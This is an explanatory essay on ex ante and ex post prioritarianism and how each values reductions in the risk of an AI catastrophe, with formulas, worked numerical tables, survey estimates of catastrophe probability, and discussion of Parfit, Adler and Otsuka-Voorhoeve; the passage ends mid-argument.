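# Ex Ante and Ex Post Prioritarianism and the Risk of AI Catastrophe

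## Priority for the worse off, and where it attaches when outcomes are uncertain

Prioritarianism is the view in ethics that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Utilitarianism is closely related but counts only the size of the benefit. Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice* describes how researchers have used prioritarianism to assess policy on taxation, health, climate and the COVID-19 pandemic.

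When a policy's effects are uncertain, prioritarians have to decide whether "worse off" refers to people's prospects or to how their lives turn out. Ex ante ("before the event") prioritarianism gives priority to people with poor prospects, while ex post ("after the event") prioritarianism gives it to people who end up with poor lives, whatever their prospects were.

The choice between ex ante and ex post prioritarianism affects how much a society should give up to lower the probability of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people at risk will be well off if no catastrophe occurs. Prioritarians give less weight to benefits for the well off, so the amount depends heavily on whether these people count as well off while they are still at risk.

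### The priority view

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known statement in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the text of a 1991 lecture: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit begins with a case from Thomas Nagel, also a philosopher, who imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the handicapped child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's numbers, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the handicapped child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb.

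A utilitarian chooses the suburb because its total is higher, 34 to 30. A prioritarian may choose the city, because the handicapped child, who would gain one unit there, is much worse off than the healthy child, who would gain five in the suburb. Prioritarianism doesn't require this choice, since Parfit leaves the degree of priority to judgement. A large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a small one to someone worse off.

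An egalitarian could also choose the city, but for a different reason. Egalitarians, in the sense that matters here, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, and prioritarians do not. Parfit illustrates the difference with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and in one sense this is because they are higher up than other people. But they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian gives extra weight to a benefit because the recipient is badly off in absolute terms, and would give it the same weight if nobody else were better off.

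Egalitarianism and prioritarianism differ most sharply when someone loses and nobody gains. Suppose a natural disaster brings the better off down to the level of everyone else. An egalitarian has to grant that this is an improvement in one respect, because the inequality has gone. Parfit calls the objection to this implication the Levelling Down Objection. It does not apply to prioritarians, who can say that the disaster made some people worse off and improved nothing.

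Adler and Norheim express the same contrast as an axiom called Separability. If a choice doesn't affect some people's well-being, their level of well-being has no bearing on which option is better. Prioritarians and utilitarians accept this, but egalitarians reject it because they think how bad it is to be at a given level depends partly on how well off others are.

### Well-being and the priority function

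Here, "well-being" means how good a person's whole life is for that person, expressed as a number comparable between people. Parfit considers other ways to identify the worse off, such as by how people are doing at a given time or how urgent their needs are. These methods can identify different people. For example, a rich person with a painful illness may be worse off this month than a healthy poor person but still have the better life overall.

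The whole-life measure makes a large difference when the risk is early death. Someone who dies suddenly at thirty after a happy youth may never have been badly off at any moment, but they count among the worse off because their life as a whole contained much less well-being than it could have. Parfit includes shorter lives, along with poverty and ill health, among the ways people can be worse off.

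The numbers also need a common unit. Parfit stipulates that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit to whoever gets it, so a rise from 99 to 100 is as good for a person as a rise from 9 to 10. Without this stipulation, it would make no sense to ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Parfit also warns that the figures look more precise than the facts they represent. Units of well-being therefore differ from units of money, since an extra thousand dollars usually benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Utilitarians have long used that fact to argue for redistribution. Prioritarians add a separate claim, that well-being itself has, in Parfit's phrase, "diminishing marginal moral importance".

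A priority function, written *g*, expresses this claim mathematically by converting a level of well-being into a quantity of moral value. The function is increasing, so more well-being is always better, and strictly concave, so each further unit of well-being adds less moral value than the one before. The square root is an example. Lifting a person from 9 to 16, a gain of 7 units, raises moral value from 3 to 4. For a person at 100, the same increase in moral value, from 10 to 11, requires a gain of 21 units.

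When there is no uncertainty, the value of an outcome is the sum of *g* over everyone in it. How much priority the worse off get then depends on how sharply *g* bends. Economists often work with a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson, who used it to measure inequality:

*g*(*w*) = *w*^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here *w* is well-being and γ (gamma) sets the degree of priority for the worse off. At γ = 0 there is no priority, and the view is utilitarianism. At γ = 1 the formula is undefined, so the logarithm is used instead. As γ grows, the view approaches absolute priority for the worst off. The square root corresponds to γ = 1/2, apart from a constant factor of two, which doesn't affect rankings.

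The square root gives fairly mild priority to the worse off, as Nagel's example of the children shows. With the square root, the suburb still wins, at 8.00 against 7.63 for the city. With γ = 2, the city narrowly wins. A prioritarian who feels strongly that the family should move to the city therefore needs a much more concave function than the square root, and conclusions drawn from the square root show the effect of only modest priority.

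### Two formulas

In his lecture, Parfit asks the reader to imagine knowing how well off each person would be in each outcome. Policy makers rarely know this. At best, they can describe each person's prospect, meaning the range of lives that person might have under an option and the probability of each. A person's expected well-being is the probability-weighted average of the well-being in those lives.

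Suppose there are several possible states of the world. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of state *s*, and let *w*ᵢ(*s*) be the well-being of person *i* if that state comes about. The symbol Σ stands for a sum, over people where it carries an *i* and over states where it carries an *s*. The two versions are then:

**Ex ante prioritarianism:** value = Σᵢ *g*( Σₛ *p*(*s*) · *w*ᵢ(*s*) )

**Ex post prioritarianism:** value = Σₛ *p*(*s*) · Σᵢ *g*( *w*ᵢ(*s*) )

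An ex ante prioritarian calculates each person's expected well-being, applies *g* to it, and adds up the results across people. An ex post prioritarian applies *g* to each person's well-being in every possible outcome, adds up the results across people to get a value for each outcome, and then takes the expected value over outcomes. The two views differ only in whether they apply *g* after or before averaging over outcomes. Some authors call them expected-utility prioritarianism and final-utility prioritarianism, respectively.

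A small gamble shows that the order matters. Someone will have a life at well-being 49 if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and nobody else is affected. Their expected well-being is (49 + 1) / 2 = 25. With the square root as *g*, the ex ante value is √25 = 5. Taking the roots first gives 7 and 1, so the ex post value is their average, 4.

A different total does not yet mean a different decision, because the two totals might still put every pair of options in the same order. They do not. Compare the gamble with a guaranteed life at 20:

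| Option | Expected well-being | Ex ante value | Ex post value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between 49 and 1 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 for certain | 20 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

An ex ante prioritarian prefers the coin toss because there is only one person's prospect to consider, and the toss gives that person higher expected well-being. An ex post prioritarian prefers the certain life because the toss could result in a life at a very low level, and the good result would not add enough moral value to make up for that loss.

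For any strictly concave *g*, the value of an average is higher than the average of the values whenever the levels being averaged differ (Jensen's inequality). A risky prospect therefore always has a lower value ex post than ex ante. The two values are equal in two cases. If each person's level is the same in every state, both formulas reduce to the simple sum of *g*. If *g* is a straight line, both reduce to expected total well-being, which a utilitarian would maximise. The two kinds of prioritarian therefore agree about every choice between certain outcomes, including Nagel's, and disagree only about risk.

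The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and the legal scholar Matthew Adler defend the ex post version. The philosopher David McCarthy finds the ex ante version the more defensible way to formalise the priority view, but thinks most supporters of the view would do better to return to utilitarianism. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, whom Adler and Norheim list among the prominent egalitarian critics, reject both versions because they think neither respects the moral difference between a risk one person runs alone and a conflict between several people. Parfit (2012) replied to them at length in *Another Defence of the Priority View*.

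### What an AI catastrophe is, and how likely people think it is

An AI catastrophe is an event, caused by advanced AI, that kills a large share or all of humanity or permanently ruins their lives. We should distinguish catastrophes that kill everyone from those that leave survivors.

If everyone dies, all the people alive at the time suffer the same fate, and no one is born later. If there are survivors, some people end up far worse off than others, even though everyone might have faced the same risk beforehand. In that case, an ex ante prioritarian sees a population with equal prospects, while an ex post prioritarian focuses on whoever will end up with a short or ruined life.

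The death toll also determines how the probability of the event translates into each person's risk. If an event with a 10% probability would kill a random tenth of humanity, each person has a 1% chance of dying in it. If the event would kill everyone, each person's chance is 10%.

Estimates of the probability vary widely, partly because people are estimating different events. Among the more careful recent figures are those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. It asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, and it asked separately about a world of slow AI progress and a world of rapid progress. In the slow world AI is merely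 a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median answers of the experts were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are conditional, so neither row is the experts' overall estimate. They also cover any death toll above a tenth of humanity, so they do not give the probability of extinction.

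Individual researchers sometimes give much higher numbers for extinction itself. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The post added to public alarm over such odds, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is a fair warning about all these estimates. The institute's figures are also judgements, though they come from a panel that was asked about a specific death toll by a specific date.

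Estimates of the risk also vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard University with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The 1,321 researchers who answered a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard audience, which had chosen to attend an event on the subject, answered a slightly different version of the question and gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. Because the estimates differ so much, it is safer to ask how each version of prioritarianism behaves across a range of probabilities than to assume a single probability.

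### The standard example

Writers often express the stakes by counting expected lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world population of over eight billion. This calculation gives every life the same weight, however well or badly it would otherwise go. A prioritarian also needs to know how well off the people at risk would be with and without the catastrophe, and whether to weight their well-being before or after averaging across possible outcomes.

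An example with one imaginary person can show this. The person's lifetime well-being is 81 without a catastrophe and 25 with one. The priority function is the square root, and both numbers are perfect squares to keep the arithmetic easy. The lower figure is above zero because a person killed by a catastrophe has usually had some good years already, but it could also describe a survivor whose later life is much worse. The person's baseline risk, which is the probability of the catastrophe before any policy reduces it, can range from almost zero to near certainty.

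## How each version values a small cut in the risk of catastrophe

To work out the moral value of a small cut in risk for one person, let *H* be the person's well-being without a catastrophe, *L* their well-being with one, and *q* the baseline risk. Their expected well-being is *H* − *q*(*H* − *L*). In the standard example, *H* is 81 and *L* is 25, so a baseline risk of 5% gives an expected well-being of 78.2.

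### The value of each unit of risk removed

For an ex post prioritarian, the moral value of this person's prospect is (1 − *q*)·*g*(*H*) + *q*·*g*(*L*). Lowering the risk shifts probability from the bad outcome to the good one, so each unit of risk removed adds *g*(*H*) − *g*(*L*).

For an ex ante prioritarian, the moral value is *g* of the person's expected well-being. Each unit of risk removed raises expected well-being by *H* − *L*, and the moral value of that gain depends on how steep the priority function is at the person's present expected well-being. The slope of *g* is written *g*′. The values per unit of risk removed are therefore:

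**Ex post:** *g*(*H*) − *g*(*L*)

**Ex ante:** *g*′( *H* − *q*(*H* − *L*) ) × (*H* − *L*)

Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, call this quantity the social value of risk reduction. They derive it for deaths from any cause and compare it with the utilitarian value, *H* − *L*.

With the square root as *g*, the ex post value in the standard example is 9 − 5 = 4, whatever the baseline risk. The slope of the square root at a level *x* is 1/(2√*x*), so at a baseline risk of 5% the ex ante value is 56/(2 × √78.2), or about 3.17. A whole unit of risk is the distance from certainty to zero, so a cut of one percentage point has about a hundredth of these values. The ex ante value changes with the baseline risk as follows:

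| Baseline risk | Expected well-being | Ex post value | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | 81 | 4 | 3.11 |
| 5% | 78.2 | 4 | 3.17 |
| 10% | 75.4 | 4 | 3.22 |
| 50% | 53 | 4 | 3.85 |
| 57% | 49 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 95% | 27.8 | 4 | 5.31 |
| Almost 100% | 25 | 4 | 5.60 |

The pattern comes from the concavity of *g*, which gets flatter as well-being rises. An ex post prioritarian in effect values a small cut in risk using the average slope of *g* between 25 and 81. An ex ante prioritarian uses the slope at the person's expected well-being. When the risk is low, expected well-being is close to 81, where the slope is below average, so the ex ante value is smaller than the ex post value. The ex ante value is larger when the risk is high, because expected well-being is then close to 25, where the slope is above average. For the square root, the two values are equal when expected well-being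 is 49, at a risk of about 57%.

Both kinds of prioritarian agree that turning a certain catastrophe into certain safety is worth 4, because it replaces a sure 25 with a sure 81. An ex post prioritarian spreads this value evenly over the hundred percentage points of risk, while an ex ante prioritarian assigns more of it to the first cuts, when the person is still likely to end up badly off, than to the last.

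The ex ante values in the table are low at small risks because the person's prospects are good, not because the benefit is improbable. Ex ante prioritarians would give exactly the same low weight to a small, certain gain for someone guaranteed a life at 78.2. Ex post prioritarians do not discount improbable benefits either, since they value a fall in risk from 5% to 4% as much as a fall from 95% to 94%.

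Most estimates of AI risk lie in the part of the table where the ex post value is larger. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2100 even in the scenario of rapid AI progress, and one person's risk of dying in such an event can't exceed the probability of the event. At risks up to 10%, an ex post prioritarian values a small cut in risk 24% to 29% more than an ex ante prioritarian does. Even the Harvard audience's average estimate, 50.5%, is below the crossing point.

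The gap widens considerably as the degree of priority increases. At a baseline risk of 5%, the ex post value is 1.26 times the ex ante value with the square root, 1.64 times with the logarithm (γ = 1), and about three times with γ = 2. The gap also widens as the bad outcome gets worse. If the catastrophe would leave the person at 1 instead of 25, the ex post value with the square root is 8, about 1.75 times the ex ante value of 4.56.

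### Why the alternative use of resources matters

The numbers 4 and 3.17 are amounts of moral value, and a policy maker needs to compare them with something else. One way is to work out how large a guaranteed gain in well-being for some other person would be as good as the cut in risk.

Suppose a policy lowers the risk from 5% to 4%. This raises the expected well-being of the person at risk by 0.56 units, so a utilitarian considers it as good as a certain gain of 0.56 units for anyone. For a prioritarian, the size of the equivalent gain depends on how well off its recipient is. If the recipient's well-being is fixed at 25, the equivalent gain is 0.40 units for an ex post prioritarian and 0.32 for an ex ante prioritarian. If it is fixed at 81, the equivalent gains are 0.72 and 0.57.

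Priority for the worse off thus lowers the value of safety in the first comparison and raises it in the second. The person at risk is the same in both, but the alternative gain gets a different weight. A small gain counts for a lot when it goes to someone at 25 and for little when it goes to someone at 81, so a smaller gain to the person at 25 is enough to match the cut in risk.

The slope of *g* shows where the switch happens. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root values the cut as if 0.56 units were going to a person fixed at 49, because the slope there equals the average slope between 25 and 81. An ex ante prioritarian values it as if the 0.56 units were going to a person fixed at 78.2. If the alternative is to help someone below 49, both value the cut less, relative to that help, than a utilitarian would. If the alternative is to help someone above 78.2, both value it more.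 Between those levels, the ex post prioritarian values the cut more than a utilitarian would, and the ex ante prioritarian values it less.

The degree of priority magnifies these effects, though very unevenly. The table gives the certain gain, in units of well-being, that would be as good as the one-point cut:

| Degree of priority | Other person at 25, ex post | Other person at 25, ex ante | Other person at 81, ex post | Other person at 81, ex ante |
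|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| γ = 2 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.86 | 0.60 |

The values in the last column hardly change. An ex ante prioritarian sees a person with a 95% chance of a life at 81 as nearly as well off as someone guaranteed that life, so giving priority to the worse off barely affects a choice between them, however strong that priority is. An ex post prioritarian considers that the same cut in risk could save someone from ending up at 25, and with strong priority values the cut at more than three times what a utilitarian would.

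All these sacrifices are measured in well-being. When the sacrifice is in money, even a utilitarian has some reason to help the poor instead of protecting the well off, because an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's well-being. Any conclusion about spending on AI safety therefore depends on where the money would otherwise go.

### When poor people face the same catastrophe

So far the only person at risk has been someone who would do well without a catastrophe. An AI catastrophe would also threaten people who are badly off already. Suppose a poor person, whose lifetime well-being would be 25 without the catastrophe and 4 with it, faces the same 5% risk. The values per unit of risk removed, with the square root, are:

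| Person at risk | Utilitarian | Ex post | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-off person (81 falling to 25) | 56 | 4 | 3.17 |
| Poor person (25 falling to 4) | 21 | 3 | 2.15 |

A utilitarian values protecting the poor person only 38% as much as protecting the well-off person, because the poor person has less to lose. The figure is 75% for an ex post prioritarian and 68% for an ex ante prioritarian. With the logarithm instead of the square root, both kinds of prioritarian would rather reduce the poor person's risk.

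Including the poor person also makes general safety measures compare more favourably with direct help for a third person whose wellbeing is fixed at 25. A utilitarian values a one-point cut in risk for both people as much as a gain of 0.77 units for the third person. The equivalent gain is 0.70 units for an ex post prioritarian and 0.53 for an ex ante prioritarian. The ex post figure is 92% of the utilitarian one, up from 72% when only the well-off person was at risk.

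Adler and colleagues model a person with wealth *c* as having well-being *u*(*c*) if they survive the period and *v*(*c*) if they die. Economists call *v* the bequest function because it represents the value to a person of leaving money to heirs. The model assumes that survival is always better than death and that extra wealth does a person more good alive than dead. Adler and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the utilitarian value of reducing a person's risk always rises with wealth, while for both kinds of prioritarian it may rise, fall or stay the same. Wealth makes survival a larger benefit, but it also lowers the person's priority by making them better off. Which effect is stronger depends on the shapes of *g*, *u* and *v*.

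Suppose two people face the same risk, and one's well-being is *k* times the other's both with and without the catastrophe. With any function in the Atkinson family, protecting the better-off person has *k*^(1−γ) times the value of protecting the other. If *k* is 4, it is worth twice as much with the square root, the same with the logarithm, and a quarter as much with γ = 2. These multiples are the same ex ante and ex post. The degree of priority can therefore matter much more than the choice of version when a policy maker compares protecting rich people with protecting poor people.

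### People already in danger

The two versions differ more clearly in how they treat baseline risk than in how they treat wealth. Adler and colleagues show that, between two equally wealthy people, an ex ante prioritarian always prefers to reduce the risk of the one more likely to die. A utilitarian and an ex post prioritarian are indifferent, because they count the gain from survival as the same size whatever the person's chance of surviving.

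Ex ante prioritarians therefore also prefer to spread risk more evenly. If two people from the standard example face risks of 90% and 10%, a policy could equalise their risks at 50% without changing the expected number of victims. With the square root, the ex ante total rises from 14.2 to 14.6, while the ex post total stays at 14. The same reasoning gives ex ante prioritarians, but not ex post prioritarians, a reason to rescue an identified person in grave danger before removing many tiny risks that add up to the same expected number of deaths.

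Cost-benefit analysis, the usual method in government, also favours people at high risk. Analysts measure the benefit of safety by the value of a statistical life, the rate at which a person would trade wealth for a lower risk of death. If someone would pay $100 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life for that person is $10 million. This rate applies to small changes in risk, so it does not imply that anyone would accept $10 million in return for certain death.

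In the one-period model, with *p* as the chance of survival, the formula is:

**Value of a statistical life** = ( *u*(*c*) − *v*(*c*) ) / ( *p*·*u*′(*c*) + (1 − *p*)·*v*′(*c*) )

The top line is the utilitarian value of reducing the risk. The bottom line is the expected benefit to the person of one more dollar. Someone who will probably die expects to leave the dollar to heirs, which benefits that person less than having it while alive, so they give up less by spending it on safety. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser named this the "dead-anyway" effect. Adler and colleagues also apply the name to ex ante prioritarianism, but for a reason unrelated to money. Ex ante prioritarians give priority to people with poor prospects, and a person likely to die has poor prospects.

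Unlike the two prioritarian measures, the value of a statistical life always rises with wealth. Rich people gain more from survival, which raises the numerator, and less from an extra dollar, which lowers the denominator. Many governments use one average figure for everybody to avoid valuing richer people's safety more highly. Adler and colleagues note that American officials rejected a higher figure for airline passengers, even though the passengers had high incomes and would have paid for the regulation themselves.

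None of these theories fully supports valuing a given cut in risk equally for everyone. A utilitarian and a cost-benefit analyst value it more for the wealthy, and an ex ante prioritarian values it more for those in danger. An ex post prioritarian can value it equally for everyone, but only under special conditions, such as when death always reduces well-being by the same proportion and *g* is the logarithm.

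### When the bad outcome is worth zero

If *g* is the logarithm or an Atkinson function with a higher γ, it falls without limit as well-being approaches zero. Economists often assume, for simplicity, that a person who dies gets no benefit from leaving money to heirs, which makes *v* zero at every level of wealth. In a one-period model, *L* is then zero, and the ex post formula breaks down because *g*(*H*) − *g*(0) is infinite. Taken literally, the formula would mean that no finite benefit to anyone could outweigh the slightest chance that one person ends up at zero.

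When *v* is zero, Adler and colleagues therefore restrict the ex post version to functions that are finite at zero, such as the square root. Under that restriction, an ex post prioritarian always values risk reduction more for the richer of two people, since both would fall to the same level and the richer one would lose more.

The ex ante version avoids this difficulty, because a person with any chance of survival has an expected well-being above zero. If death is worth zero (*L* = 0) and *g* is the logarithm, the ex ante value is 1/(1 − *q*), which is about 1.05 at a risk of 5% and doesn't depend on wealth. With *L* still zero and a more concave *g*, the value falls as wealth rises, so the ex ante version favours the poor, whereas the ex post version favours the rich.

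The problem is less severe for whole lives, since an adult who dies has already had some good years, but it remains serious for infants. Suppose a baby would have a lifetime total of 81 without a catastrophe and 1 with one. With the logarithm, the ex post value of reducing the baby's risk is 4.4. If the lower total were 0.01 instead of 1, a small difference relative to 81, the value would roughly double to 9.0. With the square root, it would rise only from 8 to 8.9. Anyone who combines ex post prioritarianism with strong priority therefore has to defend their choice of zero point, because the weight on very short lives depends on it.

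### Life spans and later dangers

A one-period model can't distinguish the death of a child from the death of a pensioner. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which each person has an age, an income for every year they live, and a probability of surviving each year. *L* becomes the well-being a person has accumulated if they die now, and a range of longer lives they might have if they survive replaces the single *H*. The ex post value of reducing someone's risk is the average of *g* over those longer lives, minus *g*(*L*). The ex ante value is the expected gain in lifetime well-being from surviving the year, multiplied by the slope of *g* at the person's expected lifetime well-being.

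In this model, higher risk in the current year leaves the ex post value unchanged and raises the ex ante value, as before. But if a person also faces a high risk in later years, they gain less by surviving this year, so the ex post value falls and the ex ante value may fall or rise.

Suppose the person in the standard example who avoids this year's catastrophe still has a 20% chance of a later one, which would leave them with a lifetime total of 36. With the square root, the ex post value of reducing this year's 5% risk falls from 4 to 3.4, and the ex ante value falls from 3.17 to 2.82. With γ = 2, the ex ante value rises by about 6%, because the person's poorer prospects give them enough extra priority to outweigh the smaller benefit. If an AI policy averts one catastrophe but leaves people exposed to another, an ex post prioritarian therefore has less reason to prevent the first, unless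 the same policy also makes later years safer.

### Priority for the young

Age affects the value of risk reduction in two ways. Young people usually have more years to gain, which matters to both utilitarians and prioritarians. Those who die young have also had less life, and only prioritarians give extra weight to that.

Adler and colleagues isolate the second effect with a case from the philosopher Greg Bognar. A single dose of a drug could give ten more years of life to one of two patients, aged 20 and 70. A utilitarian is indifferent between them. Many people would give the drug to the younger patient because they think everyone should have a fair share of life before others get more, an idea known in health ethics as "fair innings". Both kinds of prioritarian would also choose the younger patient. If each year adds one unit of well-being and *g* is the square root, saving the younger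 patient from certain death adds about 1.01 to moral value, and saving the older one adds about 0.58.

They prove that this holds generally. If two people have the same incomes and the same survival probabilities at each age, but one is younger, both kinds of prioritarian always value reducing the younger person's risk, relative to the older person's, more than a utilitarian does. A utilitarian could still favour the older person if the later years of life were much better than the earlier ones, and a prioritarian might do so too, though less strongly.

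The theorem doesn't determine how strong the extra priority is, and the versions differ on this. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, compare them in a life with two equally good periods, youth and adulthood, where those who survive youth almost certainly survive adulthood. For a utilitarian, reducing a young person's risk is worth twice as much as reducing an adult's, because two periods are at stake instead of one. With the square root, the ex post ratio is about 3.4. The ex ante ratio depends on the chance of surviving youth. When that chance is 95%, the ratio is 2.05, barely above the utilitarian one, and it exceeds the ex post ratio only when the chance is below 34%.

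The reason is the same as in the standard example. While risks are low, a young person and an adult can both expect nearly a full life, so an ex ante prioritarian sees them as almost equally well off. An ex post prioritarian instead compares the lives they would have had if they died now, which are very different.

### Simulations for the United States

Adler and colleagues estimate the size of these effects with American data. They take incomes by age from the Census Bureau and adjust national survival probabilities to reflect that richer people live longer. They follow five imaginary groups, at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of income, and assume nobody moves between groups, saves or borrows. Well-being in each year depends on the logarithm of income, and they use priority parameters of 1 and 2 for both versions.

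The effect of income on the value of risk reduction depends much more on the degree of priority, γ, than on the version of prioritarianism. Hammitt and Treich, who report the same simulation in more detail, find that at age 40 the value of a statistical life is about 30 times as high for the richest group as for the poorest. The utilitarian value of risk reduction is up to three times as high for the richest group at most ages. With γ = 1, the ratio is between about 1 and 1.5 under either prioritarian version. With γ = 2, reducing a rich person's risk is worth 0.5 to 0.7 times as much as reducing a poor person's.

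The choice of version matters more for age. Relative to the value at age 60, the ex post value of reducing risk for young people on median incomes is much higher than the utilitarian value, and the difference is larger with γ = 2 than with γ = 1. The ex ante values for both parameters are so close to the utilitarian ones that Hammitt and Treich call the curves nearly indistinguishable. In a population whose yearly risk of death is low, ex ante prioritarianism gives the young almost no extra protection, although the theorem guarantees that it gives some.

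Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, gives fuller figures for the ex post version, which he defends against the ex ante one. He divides an imaginary population into 25 equal groups, one for each combination of five ages and five income levels, based on American data. Average yearly income after taxes and benefits runs from $21,961 at the lowest level to $134,840 at the highest. The table shows the value of reducing a person's risk of death in the current year. Each theory's figures are scaled so that the value for a 60-year-old at the lowest income level is 1, so they show relative values within a theory, not which theory values safety most.

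| Age | Utilitarian, lowest income | Utilitarian, highest income | Ex post γ = 1, lowest | Ex post γ = 1, highest | Ex post γ = 2, lowest | Ex post γ = 2, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

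With γ = 1, an ex post prioritarian values a small cut in a 20-year-old's risk about five times as much as the same cut for a 60-year-old, and income makes almost no difference. With γ = 2, the cut is worth about twelve times as much for a poor 20-year-old as for a poor 60-year-old.

These parameters are less extreme than they may sound. Adler illustrates them with a transfer of income from someone in the highest group to someone in the middle one, with part of the money lost on the way. A utilitarian approves if at least 31% of the money arrives, because the same sum does more good for a person with less. For a prioritarian, the minimum is 23% with γ = 1 and 18% with γ = 2.

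Adler also calculates how much people could pay for a safety policy before it became worse than doing nothing. Suppose everyone's risk of death this year falls by 1 in 100,000 and everyone pays the same amount. The limit is $50 per person for a utilitarian, $65 for an ex post prioritarian with γ = 1, and $94 with γ = 2. If people pay in proportion to their incomes, the limits rise to $73, $105 and $165.

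Giving priority to the worse off raises the value of safety here for the same reason as in the comparison with a person fixed at 81. The same people pay for the policy and are protected by it, but the benefit goes to those who would otherwise die early, while most of the cost falls on those who turn out to live long. The order reverses if the policy protects only the 60-year-olds and everyone shares the cost equally. The limits are then $27, $24 and $20, because a 60-year-old who dies has already had more life than many of the people paying.

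The simulations are limited in that they measure quality of life by income alone, leave out children and adolescents, cover one rich country, and concern ordinary hazards such as pollution and road accidents. The focus on ordinary hazards is less serious than it seems, because both versions of prioritarianism add up values person by person. They therefore count ten deaths in one disaster the same as ten separate deaths, with no special aversion to catastrophes.

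### The young as the worst off

Ordinary deaths in rich countries come mainly in old age, after most of a full life. Unlike most hazards, an AI catastrophe that killed people of all ages would kill children and young adults in proportion to their numbers. Measured over whole lifetimes, these young victims would be among the worst-off people in the population.

This is true even of rich young people. Under the formula and incomes in Adler's simulation, someone in the highest income group who dies at 20 has a lifetime well-being of about 79, compared with about 166 for someone in the lowest group who dies at 60. An ex post prioritarian who wants to help the worst off therefore has a strong reason to protect rich 20-year-olds from catastrophe, even though they would be among the best off if it never happened.

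In the simulation's middle income group, with equal numbers at each of the five ages, the 20- and 30-year-olds account for 53% of the utilitarian value of an equal cut in everyone's risk. Their share of the ex post prioritarian value is 62% with γ = 1 and 73% with γ = 2.

If everyone would live to 81 without a catastrophe and gains one unit of well-being a year, the person in the standard example is a 25-year-old, whose lifetime well-being a catastrophe would reduce from 81 to 25. A 64-year-old's would fall from 81 to 64. With the square root and a 5% risk, a utilitarian values a small cut in the 25-year-old's risk 3.29 times as much as the same cut in the 64-year-old's. The ratio is 4 for an ex post prioritarian and 3.33 for an ex ante prioritarian. The ex ante ratio is close to the utilitarian one because both people can still expect to live nearly 81 years, so an ex ante prioritarian counts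 neither of them as badly off.

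## Thought experiments about one person: the case against weighting outcomes

Ex post prioritarians give extra weight to bad outcomes, so they are more cautious on a person's behalf than someone who only maximizes that person's expected well-being. The egalitarians Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argue in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that this extra caution is a mistake when a choice affects only one person.

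### One child or two

A later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, presents the argument through Nagel's example of the two children, with new numbers. Ann is healthy and would do better in the suburb. Her brother Ben will soon develop a serious physical disability and would do better in the city.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve then imagine an only child, Cathy, who has a 50% chance of developing the same disability and a 50% chance of staying healthy. Her parent has to choose between the same two places before anyone knows which will happen, and the move is permanent. The numbers that described Ann and Ben now describe two possible lives for Cathy:

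| Option | Ann, or Cathy if healthy | Ben, or Cathy if disabled | Average well-being | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 60 | 39 | 49.5 | 7.00 |
| Suburb | 70 | 30 | 50 | 6.92 |

A utilitarian prefers the suburb for both families. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root of well-being prefers the city for both, because Ben is badly off and Cathy might turn out to be. An ex ante prioritarian prefers the city for Ann and Ben, because Ben has the worse prospects, but the suburb for Cathy, because her expected well-being is 50 there and 49.5 in the city.

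Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with the ex ante prioritarian about both families. They think that the parent of two should move to the city for Ben's sake, but that a parent thinking only of Cathy may choose the suburb.

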